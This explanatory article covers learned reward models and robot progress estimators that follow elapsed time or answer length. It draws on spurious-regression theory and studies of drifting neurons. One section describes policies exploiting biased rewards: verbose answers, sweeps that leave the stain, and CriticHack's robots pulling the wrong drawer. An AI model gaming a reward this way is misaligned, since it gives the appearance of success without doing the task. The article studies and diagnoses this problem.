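# Learned rewards and progress estimates that follow elapsed time or length instead of the task

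## What does it mean for a learned reward to follow time or length?

Many AI systems are trained with a learned reward, which is a score that another trained model gives to a robot's attempt at a task or a language model's answer. Training adjusts the robot's controller or the language model to raise this score. Developers use learned rewards when nobody can write an exact rule for success, as with a helpful reply or a neatly folded shirt. But the score is only an estimate, and it can rise because an attempt has lasted longer or an answer is longer, even if the attempt is no closer to success or the answer is no better.

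Suppose a robot is told to wipe a stain off a table. It sweeps a rag across the table and stops, but the stain is still there. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a benchmark of robot reward models. A score that tracks motion, elapsed time or resemblance to videos of successful wiping will rise throughout the attempt, even though the robot failed.

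The same problem arises with written answers, where the reward can follow length instead of elapsed time. Suppose two answers to a maths question are both correct, but the second spells out the same working at greater length. If the second scores higher, the extra reward is for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists this among the known biases of reward models, which often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are.

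### Policies, episodes and the models that score them

The *policy* is the model or agent in training, which chooses actions or writes text. Formally, it is a function from the present situation to probabilities over what to do next. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, such as one robot run, one game or one written answer. In the usual language-model set-up, an episode is a single prompt and a single answer, and the reward comes once, for the complete answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A robot or a game-playing agent may receive reward at every step.

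The *task state* is the set of task conditions that hold at a given moment, regardless of what the agent did earlier. If the robot wipes the stain away and then spills coffee on the same spot, the task state no longer includes a clean table.

Researchers use the word "reward" for models that estimate different things. A *reward model* in the strict sense scores behaviour, and training pushes the policy to raise that score. A *progress estimator* estimates how far a task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that progress estimates are appealing because a signal at the end of a run shows only whether the robot succeeded, not which of its hundreds of movements helped, did nothing or undid earlier work. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a typical recent design, in which the model receives the instruction,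 an image of the starting scene, a short stretch of recent video and, optionally, a picture of the finished task. Its output can stay level while work stalls and fall when the robot loses progress.

A *value function*, or *critic*, looks forward. It estimates the total reward that the policy can expect from the present point of the episode onwards:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{k} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

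Here $s$ is the current situation, $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Value can stay high when progress falls, for example when a robot drops a cup it had already placed but its policy nearly always picks the cup up again. Liang and colleagues make this point about lost achievements in general. We therefore cannot call a score wrong until we know whether it is supposed to estimate value or progress.

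### How human comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model comes from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model that gives each answer a score $r$, on the assumption that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

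$$P(\text{answer } A \text{ preferred to answer } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all comparisons.

The formula has no separate term for quality. The gap between two scores is whatever best fits people's choices, regardless of their reasons. Suppose that, between answers of equal quality, raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, so the reward model scores the longer answer about 0.41 points higher even though it is no better.

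Adding the same constant to both scores in the formula doesn't change any probability. The comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If a long answer to one question scores 3 and a short answer to a different question scores 1, the gap by itself is no evidence about length. Measuring the effect of length requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

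### Four routes by which time or length gets in

A learned reward follows time most directly when its training label is elapsed time. Developers often label each frame of a successful demonstration video with $t/T$, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. *UR-VC* (2026) shows a real robot episode in which this kind of label keeps rising while a slipping grasp wrinkles a cloth again.

In language models, the learned reward usually follows length because raters' preferences correlate with it. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly.

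Reward can also add up with each step. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the agent earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up, so a longer episode earns more.

Finally, a sensor reading or other recorded signal can drift slowly in one direction for reasons unrelated to what it measures. Over a single session, it will then seem to track anything else that changes slowly, including progress and value.

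These routes need different remedies. More demonstrations will not fix a progress estimator whose labels are based on elapsed time, because the new videos will be labeled the same way. The problem is also hard to see in the training data, because time and progress rise together in successful demonstrations and diverge only when a robot stalls, fails or loses progress. With human raters the problem is *confounding*, where two quantities correlate because each is related to a third that the analysis leaves out. Thorough answers tend to be long, and a record of which answer a rater preferred does not show whether the rater preferred it for its thoroughness or its length. A reward for each step may not be a fault, since the goal in CartPole is to keep the pole up for longer. When an instrument drifts, the correlation may be a coincidence between two slowly changing series, a problem that has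 its own statistical theory.

### When a score should follow time or length

Answering a request for a full derivation takes more words than answering a request for a date. A reward model would be worse if, to stay neutral about length, it scored a one-line reply to the first request the same as a complete derivation.

Similarly, a value function should account for the time left when a task has a deadline. If the robot has two minutes to clean the table, a half-wiped table is a better position with ninety seconds left than with five. A progress estimator should give the same number at both moments, because it measures only how much of the table is clean.

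Some models have time remaining as their stated target. Liang and colleagues describe one, RynnValue, that predicts the seconds to completion. A slow but correct run has more seconds left than a fast run in the same task state, so the model can correctly make different predictions for two identical tables. But a robot that has stopped with the stain still on the table gets no closer to finishing as time passes.

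Lamparth and colleagues give the distinction a formal shape for written answers. They call an interpretable surface attribute of an answer, such as its length, a *feature*. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $R(x,y)$ for the true reward, meaning how good the answer really is. Length is *spurious* if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid x,\ \text{all other features of } y\right]$$

does not depend on length, and structurally relevant otherwise. In words: once one knows the prompt and everything else on the list about the answer, hearing how long it is should not change one's estimate of how good it is.

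The definition depends on the list of features and the collection of answers used. If the list omits thoroughness, length may count as relevant merely because thorough answers tend to be long. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and describe their definition as conservative, since the features that cause an answer to be good cannot be fully determined from preference data alone.

### Changing only the length, or only the time

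A more direct test is to change only the length of an answer, or only the time at which a task state occurs, and see whether the score changes. For answers, this means comparing $r(x, y_{\text{long}})$ with $r(x, y_{\text{short}})$, where both answers have the same content and respond to the same prompt. For episodes, it means comparing the scores of the same task state when the agent reaches it early and when it reaches it late. If the score changes and nothing in the target explains the change, the score is following length or time. This includes cases where a reward model gives an answer a lower score for being long, which may also happen.

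In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a version of this test from grade-school maths questions. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer and a concise correct one, then rewrote the correct answer to be more verbose. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five reward models they tested failed this standard to some degree. An older one favoured the verbose answers, and several newer ones penalised them.

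It is hard to change only the length of an answer, because padding also dilutes the content, and a reader who wanted a quick reply might reasonably mark it down for that. Fein and colleagues therefore ask for something few people would dispute, that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one. They do not ask for neutrality about length in every case.

To check whether a robot's progress score follows time, one can look at the common stretches of an episode where time passes but the task does not advance. Zhang and colleagues note that real progress can jump suddenly when a robot finishes a major subgoal, and can plateau for a long time during waiting, searching or careful alignment. A score that climbs smoothly across a plateau may be following time instead of the task, and a score that climbs while the robot undoes its own work is wrong.

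### Why training on the score makes the fault worse

A score that partly follows time or length may do little harm when people use it only to sort finished work, because picking the best of several recorded runs just requires ranking those runs correctly. Training a policy on the score is riskier because the policy produces new episodes, and training reinforces the ones that score well. If some episodes have the cue but don't accomplish the task, such as sweeping that leaves the table dirty or a long answer that lacks the needed content, training will move the policy towards them.

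RLHF can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger one in the policy. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the policy near its starting point. The best policy under this combined objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. In the earlier example, raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which produced a reward gap of 0.41 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that started out writing both answers equally often would end up writing the longer one about 58 times as often as the shorter. These numbers are only an illustration, and real training stops short of the optimum.

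Lambert calls the general pattern *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while quality, as measured by separate evaluations, peaks and then declines. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before.

A label computed directly from elapsed time fails in a different way, because it ignores what the robot does. Under the label $t/T$, any $k$ steps of an episode add $k/T$ to the score. *UR-VC* points out that this signal therefore cannot distinguish an action that smooths the cloth from one that stalls or makes the cloth worse. An estimator that learns such labels from images may do better because it uses information from the scene, but it may also rely on whatever in the scene changes with time.

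*CriticHack* (2026) tests this kind of pressure directly by training robot policies against frozen visual reward models and checking the results against the simulator's own record, which the reward models never see. In one task the robot must open the middle drawer while the upper drawer is already partly open, and pulling the upper one further out counts as a wrong-object failure. Liang and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that optimisation against a frozen reward can raise task success and wrong-object failures together. The cue here is a moving drawer rather than elapsed time, but the same mechanism applies. For the wiping robot, the equivalent would be a long, convincing sweep over a part of the table that never had a stain.

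## Why do unrelated series that trend look related?

Two series that each change slowly will often correlate strongly over a limited period, even if nothing connects them. Economists have studied this problem closely because prices, wages and output nearly all grow or drift. Their results apply to any slowly changing series, including the average length of a language model's answers.

### Yule's two explanations

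The British statistician Udny Yule described two ways in which a correlation can mislead. The first, which he set out in 1897, is what statisticians now call confounding, as Castle and Hendry recount in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*. In the simplest case, two quantities $x$ and $y$ each depend linearly on a third quantity $z$ and have no other connection. Their correlation is then

$$r_{xy} = r_{xz}\, r_{yz}$$

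Suppose an answer's thoroughness correlates at 0.7 both with its length and with how much raters like it. Length and liking will then correlate at 0.49, even if no rater cares about length. Collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of 0.49, because the correlation is real among those answers. Removing it requires measuring thoroughness and comparing equally thorough answers.

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), Yule examined correlations that no third quantity seemed to explain. In his example, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their yearly values had a correlation of 0.95. By the usual test, this could hardly be chance. If the 46 pairs of numbers were independent draws from a population with no correlation, the standard error of the sample correlation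 would be $1/\sqrt{46}$, or about 0.15, and the observed value was more than six times that.

Yule thought the correlation between the two declines was a fluke. He rejected the idea that the progress of science explained both, which he attributed to an imagined enthusiast. He also rejected the stock explanation that both series were under the influence of time, writing, "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor". But if the correlation was a fluke, the formula for how often such flukes occur had to be badly wrong.

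The formula holds only if each observation is independent of the one before, but years with high death rates usually come next to each other. Yule illustrated the problem with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a complete cycle is zero, but over a small part of the cycle both waves are nearly straight lines, so they correlate at almost exactly +1 or −1. As long as the window is shorter than the cycle, the most common correlations are the ones furthest from the true value of zero.

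He then tested the idea with playing cards and numbered counters. The correlations between pairs of unrelated random series, each ten values long, had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the theory predicts. When he replaced each series with its running total, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. Castle and Hendry note that if one takes running totals a second time, the most likely correlations between unrelated series are close to +1 and −1.

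A running total of random draws is a *random walk*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a new random step $\varepsilon_t$, so the effect of each step never fades. Econometricians say a random walk has a *unit root* because the coefficient on the previous value is exactly one.

### Regressions between random walks

By the 1970s, economists regularly published equations that fitted their data almost perfectly but had errors that barely changed from one period to the next. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Granger and Newbold suspected that many of these equations described no real relationship.

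The equations were regressions, which in the simplest case fit a straight line $y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the error. Researchers judge such a line by three numbers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $y$ that the line accounts for. The *t-statistic* is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. If the true slope is zero and the errors are independent, the t-statistic goes beyond about ±2 only 5% of the time, so researchers treat a larger value as evidence of a relationship. The *Durbin–Watson statistic* checks whether the errors really are independent, by comparing each fitted error $\hat u_t$ with the one before:

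$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} (\hat u_t - \hat u_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat u_t^2}$$

It is close to 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated and close to 0 when each error is nearly the same as the last.

Granger and Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The true slope was always zero, but about three quarters of the regressions showed a relationship significant at the 5% level. The t-statistics averaged 4.5 in size, where independent observations would have given about 0.8, so the usual standard error was too small by a factor of roughly 5.6. Keeping false positives to 5% would have required a t-value cutoff of 11.2 instead of 2.

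In a second experiment, they regressed one random walk on up to five others unrelated to it. They then ran the same kind of regression on the *first differences*, the changes in each series from one step to the next.

| Unrelated explanatory series | False findings, levels | Average adjusted $R^2$, levels | Average Durbin–Watson, levels | False findings, first differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 8% |
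| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 6% |

With five irrelevant series, 96 out of 100 regressions appeared to find a relationship, and the average adjusted $R^2$, which already corrects for the number of explanatory series, was above 0.5. After differencing, the rate of false findings was close to the correct 5%. Differencing worked less well when each series was a random walk plus independent noise. It cut the rate of false findings from 64–90% to 7–13%, which was still about twice the correct rate on average.

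They also gave a real example, an earlier study that had regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and on autonomous expenditure, the part of spending treated as independent of current income. In levels, the adjusted $R^2$ was 0.99 and the Durbin–Watson statistic was 0.59. In year-to-year changes, the adjusted $R^2$ was −0.03, so the two variables explained none of the variation in consumption growth. The 0.99 was therefore no evidence that money and consumption are related, though the result for changes does not prove that they are unrelated.

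### Why slow change inflates a correlation

Granger and Newbold explain their results with a formula for the variance of a sample correlation $R$ between two independent series of length $T$. In each series, a value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a new random shock:

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + a_t, \qquad x_t = \phi^* x_{t-1} + \alpha_t$$

The coefficients $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ measure persistence. A coefficient of 0 means that successive values are independent, and a coefficient of 1 gives a random walk. For values below 1, approximately,

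$$\operatorname{var}(R) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

The second factor is the sum $1 + 2\phi\phi^* + 2(\phi\phi^*)^2 + \dots$. If both series happen to be high at one moment, they will probably both still be high at the next, so the same coincidence counts again with weight $\phi\phi^*$. Two steps later it counts with weight $(\phi\phi^*)^2$, and so on. These weights are doubled because coincidences carry over from earlier moments as well as into later ones.

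With $T = 20$ and $\phi = \phi^* = 0.9$, $\phi\phi^* = 0.81$ and the variance of $R$ is $(1/20)(1.81/0.19)$, or about 0.48. For independent observations it would be $1/20$, or 0.05, so the effective sample size is about 2 instead of 20. Since $R$ averages zero, its variance is also the average value of $R^2$, which means that two unrelated series like these will, on average, appear to share nearly half of their variation.

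Persistence also changes the shape of the distribution of $R$. A uniform distribution between −1 and +1 has a variance of one third. Once the variance of $R$ exceeds that, correlations near zero can no longer be the single most common outcome. For series of length 20, this happens when both persistence coefficients are above 0.86.

If either coefficient is zero, the formula gives the ordinary value of $1/T$, so the problem arises only when both series are persistent. Simulations in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series* (Granger, Hyung and Jeon, 1998) confirmed this. Regressing a random walk on pure noise, or noise on a random walk, gave false findings about 5% of the time, the expected rate.

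Their main result concerns *stationary* series, which fluctuate around a fixed average with a stable spread. Many people had assumed that only random walks and similar series cause trouble. But when Granger and colleagues regressed independent stationary series on each other, they got false findings about 30% of the time with persistence of 0.75 in both series, and about 52% of the time with persistence of 0.9. The rates were much the same for 100 observations as for 10,000. They also worked out the theory. In a long sample the variance of the t-statistic, which should be 1, approaches

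$$\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

which is the factor in the correlation formula. At a persistence of 0.9 it equals about 9.5, so the t-statistic has a standard deviation of about 3.1 and goes beyond ±2 about half the time.

### Why a longer record may not help

With stationary series a longer record does at least bring the correlation itself closer to zero, even though the usual test goes on giving false findings at the same rate. With random walks it doesn't. The econometrician Peter Phillips proved this in 1986, and Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, sets out the argument. When one regresses a random walk on an independent random walk, three things happen as the record gets longer:

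- the t-statistic grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$;
- $R^2$ does not settle to zero;
- the Durbin–Watson statistic tends to zero.

A random walk wanders further from its starting point the longer it runs. After $T$ steps its typical squared distance from the start is proportional to $T$, so the sum of squares over the whole record is proportional to $T^2$. The estimated slope is the ratio of two sums of this size, so it stays random instead of shrinking to zero as $T$ grows. The errors wander as well, with a variance proportional to $T$. The usual formula for the standard error of the slope divides that variance by the sum of squares of $x$ and takes the square root, which gives $\sqrt{T/T^2} = 1/\sqrt{T}$. The t-statistic is the slope divided by this standard error, so it grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The Durbin–Watson statistic falls because its numerator contains only single steps and grows like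 $T$, while its denominator grows like $T^2$.

Unrelated random walks often look related at ordinary sample sizes. In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* (2010), McCallum regressed simulated independent random walks on each other 10,000 times at each of several lengths. The share of regressions that falsely found a relationship rose from 67% at 50 steps to 77% at 100 and 93% at 1,000.

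The sample correlation between two unrelated random walks can fall anywhere between −1 and +1 however long the record is, as Johansen (2007) explains in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*. Yule had expected the correlation between marriages and deaths to disappear in a much longer record. That would happen with his sine waves, which eventually complete their cycle, and with any stationary series.

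### Series with a steady trend

A series can also change slowly because it follows a *deterministic trend*, rising or falling by a fixed amount per step, with fluctuations around that line. Suppose $x_t = bt + u_t$ and $y_t = ct + v_t$, where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are independent noise. Johansen shows that as the series get longer, their sample correlation approaches +1 if the trends have the same direction and −1 if they have opposite directions. The limit would be the same even if the fluctuations were strongly correlated with the opposite sign.

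Unrelated series that trend can correlate strongly even over short records. If two unrelated series each rise by 0.05 per step, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the rise in a single step is too small to see. Yet the correlation between them is about 0.68 after 100 steps and about 0.89 after 200.

Random walks can have a trend too, if their average step, called the *drift*, is not zero. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, shows that when a random walk with drift, $y$, is regressed on an unrelated one, $x$, the slope tends to the drift of $y$ divided by the drift of $x$. He simulated series of 500 steps with drifts of 0.2 for $y$ and 0.1 for $x$. The slopes averaged 2 and the t-statistics averaged 233. A researcher who saw these results would be sure that $y$ rises by two units for each unit of $x$, and would not notice the mistake until one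 of the trends changed.

We can conclude only that both series trended during the period from a correlation of this kind. The trends may or may not have a cause worth knowing about. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, which correlate although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Johansen agrees with the economist Kevin Hoover's reply that the correlation exists only in the sample, because both series trend with time.

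### Differencing, detrending and cointegration

*Differencing* replaces each value with its change since the previous step, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. For a random walk, this leaves only the independent shocks, so the ordinary tests work again. For a series with a deterministic trend, the trend becomes a constant, which the regression's intercept absorbs.

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing any series whose successive values are highly correlated, but they did not think this would solve the problem in every case. They suggested fitting models to both the levels and the changes and interpreting the two together. Differencing can leave the trend hard to detect among the noise. In the earlier example, the trend adds 0.05 per step, while the noise in each change has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Differencing pure noise also creates a correlation of −0.5 between successive changes,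 as Yule had noted, which is why differencing only partly removed the spurious relationships between Granger and Newbold's noisy random walks.

A more serious drawback is that differences show only how $y$ responds to $x$ within a single step. Castle and Hendry point out that this short-run response can be very different from the long-run relation. Household spending may react little to one quarter's change in income and still follow income closely over decades, so someone who looked only at quarterly changes could miss the connection.

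*Detrending* means fitting a line, or some other function of time, to a series and keeping the residuals. This is the right treatment when the trend is deterministic, although the residuals may still be persistent enough to need corrected standard errors. It fails for random walks, because the t-statistic from regressing a random walk on time grows with $\sqrt{T}$, just as it does when one random walk is regressed on another. The researcher will therefore nearly always find a trend that does not exist. Ventosa-Santaulària notes that the residuals can still produce spurious results after this trend is removed.

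*Cointegration* is the case in which two drifting series really do belong together. Each of them wanders without limit, but for some number $\beta$ the gap

$$z_t = y_t - \beta x_t$$

is stationary, so it keeps returning to a stable level. At least one of the series must then respond to the gap. The standard way to write this is an *error-correction* equation, here in its simplest form:

$$\Delta y_t = c - \theta\,(y_{t-1} - \beta x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

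When $y$ is above its usual position relative to $x$, it tends to fall back, at a speed given by $\theta$.

Johansen gives the example of Australian and American interest rates from 1972 to 1991. Their simple correlation was 0.60, which he considers useless for series like these. The cointegration analysis is much more informative. It shows that the gap between the two rates kept returning to the same level. The Australian rate closed about 17% of any deviation each quarter, while the American rate did not respond detectably. So the two rates were connected, with the Australian rate adjusting to the American one.

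Researchers test for cointegration by estimating $\beta$ with ordinary least squares and checking whether the errors behave like a random walk. If they do, there is no evidence of a stable relation. Whelan warns that this check needs stricter thresholds than usual because least squares can produce errors that look stationary even when the series are unrelated.

In 1977 David Hendry argued that, in Castle and Hendry's words, "nonsense regressions were a nonsense problem", because adding past values of the variables would solve it. His argument required some gap between drifting series to stay stable. Granger believed this was impossible, but while trying to prove that, he discovered the conditions under which it happens.

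### Is it only a failure to check the errors?

McCallum continues this criticism, arguing that a spurious regression between random walks comes with an obvious warning, a low Durbin–Watson statistic. The statistic was below 1 in 99.5% of the regressions in his simulations with 50 steps. In his view, any competent researcher would then refit the model, allowing each error to be a fraction $\rho$ of the previous error plus a new shock.

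That correction removed most of the false findings. At the 5% level, their rate fell from 67% to 8.8% with 50 steps, and from 93% to 5.3% with 1,000. For stationary series with persistence of 0.8 and 50 observations, it fell from 34% to 6.5%. The correction works because it amounts to regressing $y_t - \rho y_{t-1}$ on $x_t - \rho x_{t-1}$. For random walks the estimate of $\rho$ is close to 1, so this is nearly the same as differencing.

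McCallum found the simple correction less effective for *integrated moving averages*, which are series whose successive steps are correlated, such as a random walk with added noise. In a typical case, the correction still left a false-finding rate of 17% with 50 steps and 13% with 1,000. A richer model of the errors lowered these rates to 14% and 5%.

Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016), in *A comment on ‘resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors’*, cite earlier evidence that McCallum's correction does not always work. They examine two similar remedies, adding the previous value of $y$ to the regression and using first differences. For pure random walks, adding the previous value still gave about 17% false findings at the usual threshold of 1.96. The rate fell to 5% only when they raised the threshold to about 2.7.

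The remedies did much worse on random walks whose drift changed halfway through. Adding the previous value gave false findings every time, and differencing gave them in 30% to 35% of cases. Both series changed slope at the same point, so their differences stepped up together and still looked related. This limit matters for any record in which outside events affect many quantities at once.

McCallum notes that he covered only the most common types of series in the literature, and for those his results are convincing. He and Granger and colleagues disagree less than his title suggests. They also trace the problem to a badly specified model, although they prefer adding past values of the variables to correcting the errors afterwards. But this defence depends on someone fitting a regression and checking its errors. A researcher who reports only a correlation coefficient, or plots two rising curves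 on the same chart, has no Durbin–Watson statistic to reveal the problem.

In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, Phillips questions the word "spurious", arguing that a regression between independent trending series can be a valid representation of the data. Ventosa-Santaulària explains that, over a given period, combinations of trends or of other random walks can describe the path of a random walk, much as a set of coordinates describes a curve. This is a reasonable defence of such regressions as descriptions, but it gives no reason to expect that changing $x$ would change $y$, which is what matters when someone plans to train a policy on $x$.

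### Confounding, shared trends and drift in learned scores

Learned scores can go wrong in ways that match each part of this theory.

Length bias across a language model's answers is a confounding problem. The answers in a preference dataset have no order in time, so a shock cannot carry over from one to the next, and subtracting each answer's length from the next one's would not help. The solution is to hold the content fixed, as Fein and colleagues did with their maths answers. This comparison also reveals any part of the bias that comes from a direct preference for length, which is not confounding.

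Within a successful robot episode, progress and elapsed time share a deterministic trend. Both start near 0 and end near 1, so almost any score that rises during the episode will correlate strongly with both. If a robot achieves nothing in the first half of an episode and then completes the task at a steady pace, its true progress still correlates with elapsed time at 0.89. A progress estimator that only reported the time would look accurate, even though it would show progress throughout the first half, when there was none. An episode like this is short and has a definite end, so results about random walks that wander indefinitely do not apply. The useful question, as in detrending, is what the score adds once we know the elapsed time.

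Training logs and drifting recordings are true examples of the problem Granger and Newbold described. Each training update changes a policy's parameters only slightly, so its average answer length and its accuracy both carry over from one log entry to the next. In neuroscience, a recorded signal can wander in a similar way over a session. Accuracy cannot be a random walk, because it must stay between 0% and 100%, but Granger and colleagues' results for stationary series show that high persistence is enough to cause false findings. By the variance formula, if two unrelated curves in a log of 1,000 entries both have a persistence of 0.99, the log provides only about as much information about their correlation as ten independent observations would.

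Differencing and cointegration are the right tools for such records, but neither is reliable if an outside event, such as a change in the training settings, moved both curves at once. Repeating the run from a different random starting point gives evidence that a longer log cannot. If answer length and accuracy drifted upwards together by chance in one run, there is no reason to expect the same in the next. If they rise together every time, chance drift is an unlikely explanation, though both may still be following a trend common to all the runs.

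## Can slow drift pass for a value signal?

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when looking for value estimates in the brain. According to many theories of learning, an animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions keeps a running estimate of the reward each one brings, its *action value*. Several studies reported that 10–40% of neurons in the striatum, a brain region that helps animals learn from reward, encode action values. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that slow drift in the neurons' firing could produce the same result.

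### Random walks that look like value neurons

Nobody can observe an action value directly, so researchers infer it from the animal's choices and rewards, usually with a model called Q-learning. After each trial $t$, the model moves the value of the chosen action $i$ part of the way towards the reward received:

$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,\big(R(t) - Q_i(t)\big)$$

Here $R(t)$ is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the chosen action's value moves. The other action's value stays the same. The probability of choosing action 1 is $\sigma(\beta(Q_1 - Q_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the animal favours the action with the higher value. Researchers find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the animal's choices and use them to compute $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for every trial. They then regress each neuron's *spike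 count*, the number of electrical pulses it fires in a trial, on $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. In the standard analysis, a neuron counts as an action-value neuron if its t-statistic is beyond ±2 for exactly one of the two values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested this method on a simulated animal that learned by Q-learning with $\alpha = 0.1$. Each session had four blocks and lasted 174 trials on average. The two actions' chances of reward changed only between blocks, for example from 10% and 50% to 90% and 50%. They first simulated neurons that encoded one of the action values. The regression identified only 42% of them, mainly because spike counts are noisy.

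They then simulated 20,000 neurons that had nothing to do with the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk that started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a step with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every trial. When they paired these neurons with randomly chosen sessions, the regression again classified 42% as action-value neurons. Two tests at the 5% level should have produced slightly under 10%. In these simulations, the regression therefore gave the same percentage for a population made up entirely of unrelated drifting neurons as for one made up entirely of value neurons.

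As with any two persistent series, the error arises only when both the action values and the firing rate change slowly. Action values change slowly because each reward moves them only a tenth of the way, and the firing rate changes slowly because it drifts, so a single chance agreement can last for dozens of trials. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein set the random steps to zero, the false findings fell to just under 10%. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false findings, which is what the theory of random walks would predict.

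Real neurons need not behave like random walks, so a further test regressed real recordings on the simulated action values. It classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value neurons". The recordings were unrelated to the simulated sessions, so any apparent relationship was false.

### A stricter test, and a second confound

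If a neuron encodes action values, it should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from other sessions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore regressed each neuron's spike counts on the values from every session. They accepted a neuron only if its own session gave one of the most extreme t-statistics. This test reduced false positives among the random-walk neurons to about the expected 10%, but it detected only 29% of the neurons that did encode action values.

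They applied the test to 214 neurons that other researchers had recorded in rats' basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum. At a 1% threshold, the ordinary regression classified 32% of them as action-value neurons, and the stricter test classified 3.6%. Chance would produce about 2%. The recordings therefore offer little evidence of action values, but the result doesn't rule them out, because the stricter test misses most true value neurons in simulation.

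Even a neuron that is related to the task may not encode value. An animal's policy, here the probability that it picks action 1, rises with $Q_1$ and falls with $Q_2$. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that adjusted its policy directly, without computing any values, and neurons that encoded this policy. The standard method classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. A policy neuron should correlate with both values, in opposite directions, but noise often makes one of the correlations non-significant, so the neuron appears to encode only the other value. Correcting for drift does not fix this, because the correlation between policy and value is real.

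### What survived a reanalysis

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own earlier recordings in reply. They agreed that drift produces false findings, but wanted to measure the effect with simulated neurons that drifted no more than real ones. Each simulated firing rate was 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock. They chose 0.8 so that the simulated spike counts matched the recorded ones, whose correlation between successive trials averaged 0.19. Noise in the spike counts makes this correlation much lower than 0.8.

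The ordinary regression classified just over 10% of these unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, when the criterion should have given about 5%. That is about twice the expected error rate, compared with more than four times for the random walks. Adding the spike counts from the previous three trials to the regression brought the rate down to chance.

Four tests based on artificial data also gave about 5%. Two replaced the animal's behaviour with behaviour from another session or with choices simulated by a learning model. The other two scrambled the neural data by splitting the spike counts into waves of different frequencies, then randomly shifting the timing of each wave while keeping its size. The resulting series varies about as slowly as the original but has no connection to the task.

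Shin and colleagues then applied these tests to recordings from eight brain areas in rats. With three of the four tests, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Swapping behaviour between sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, yielded fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum and hippocampus.

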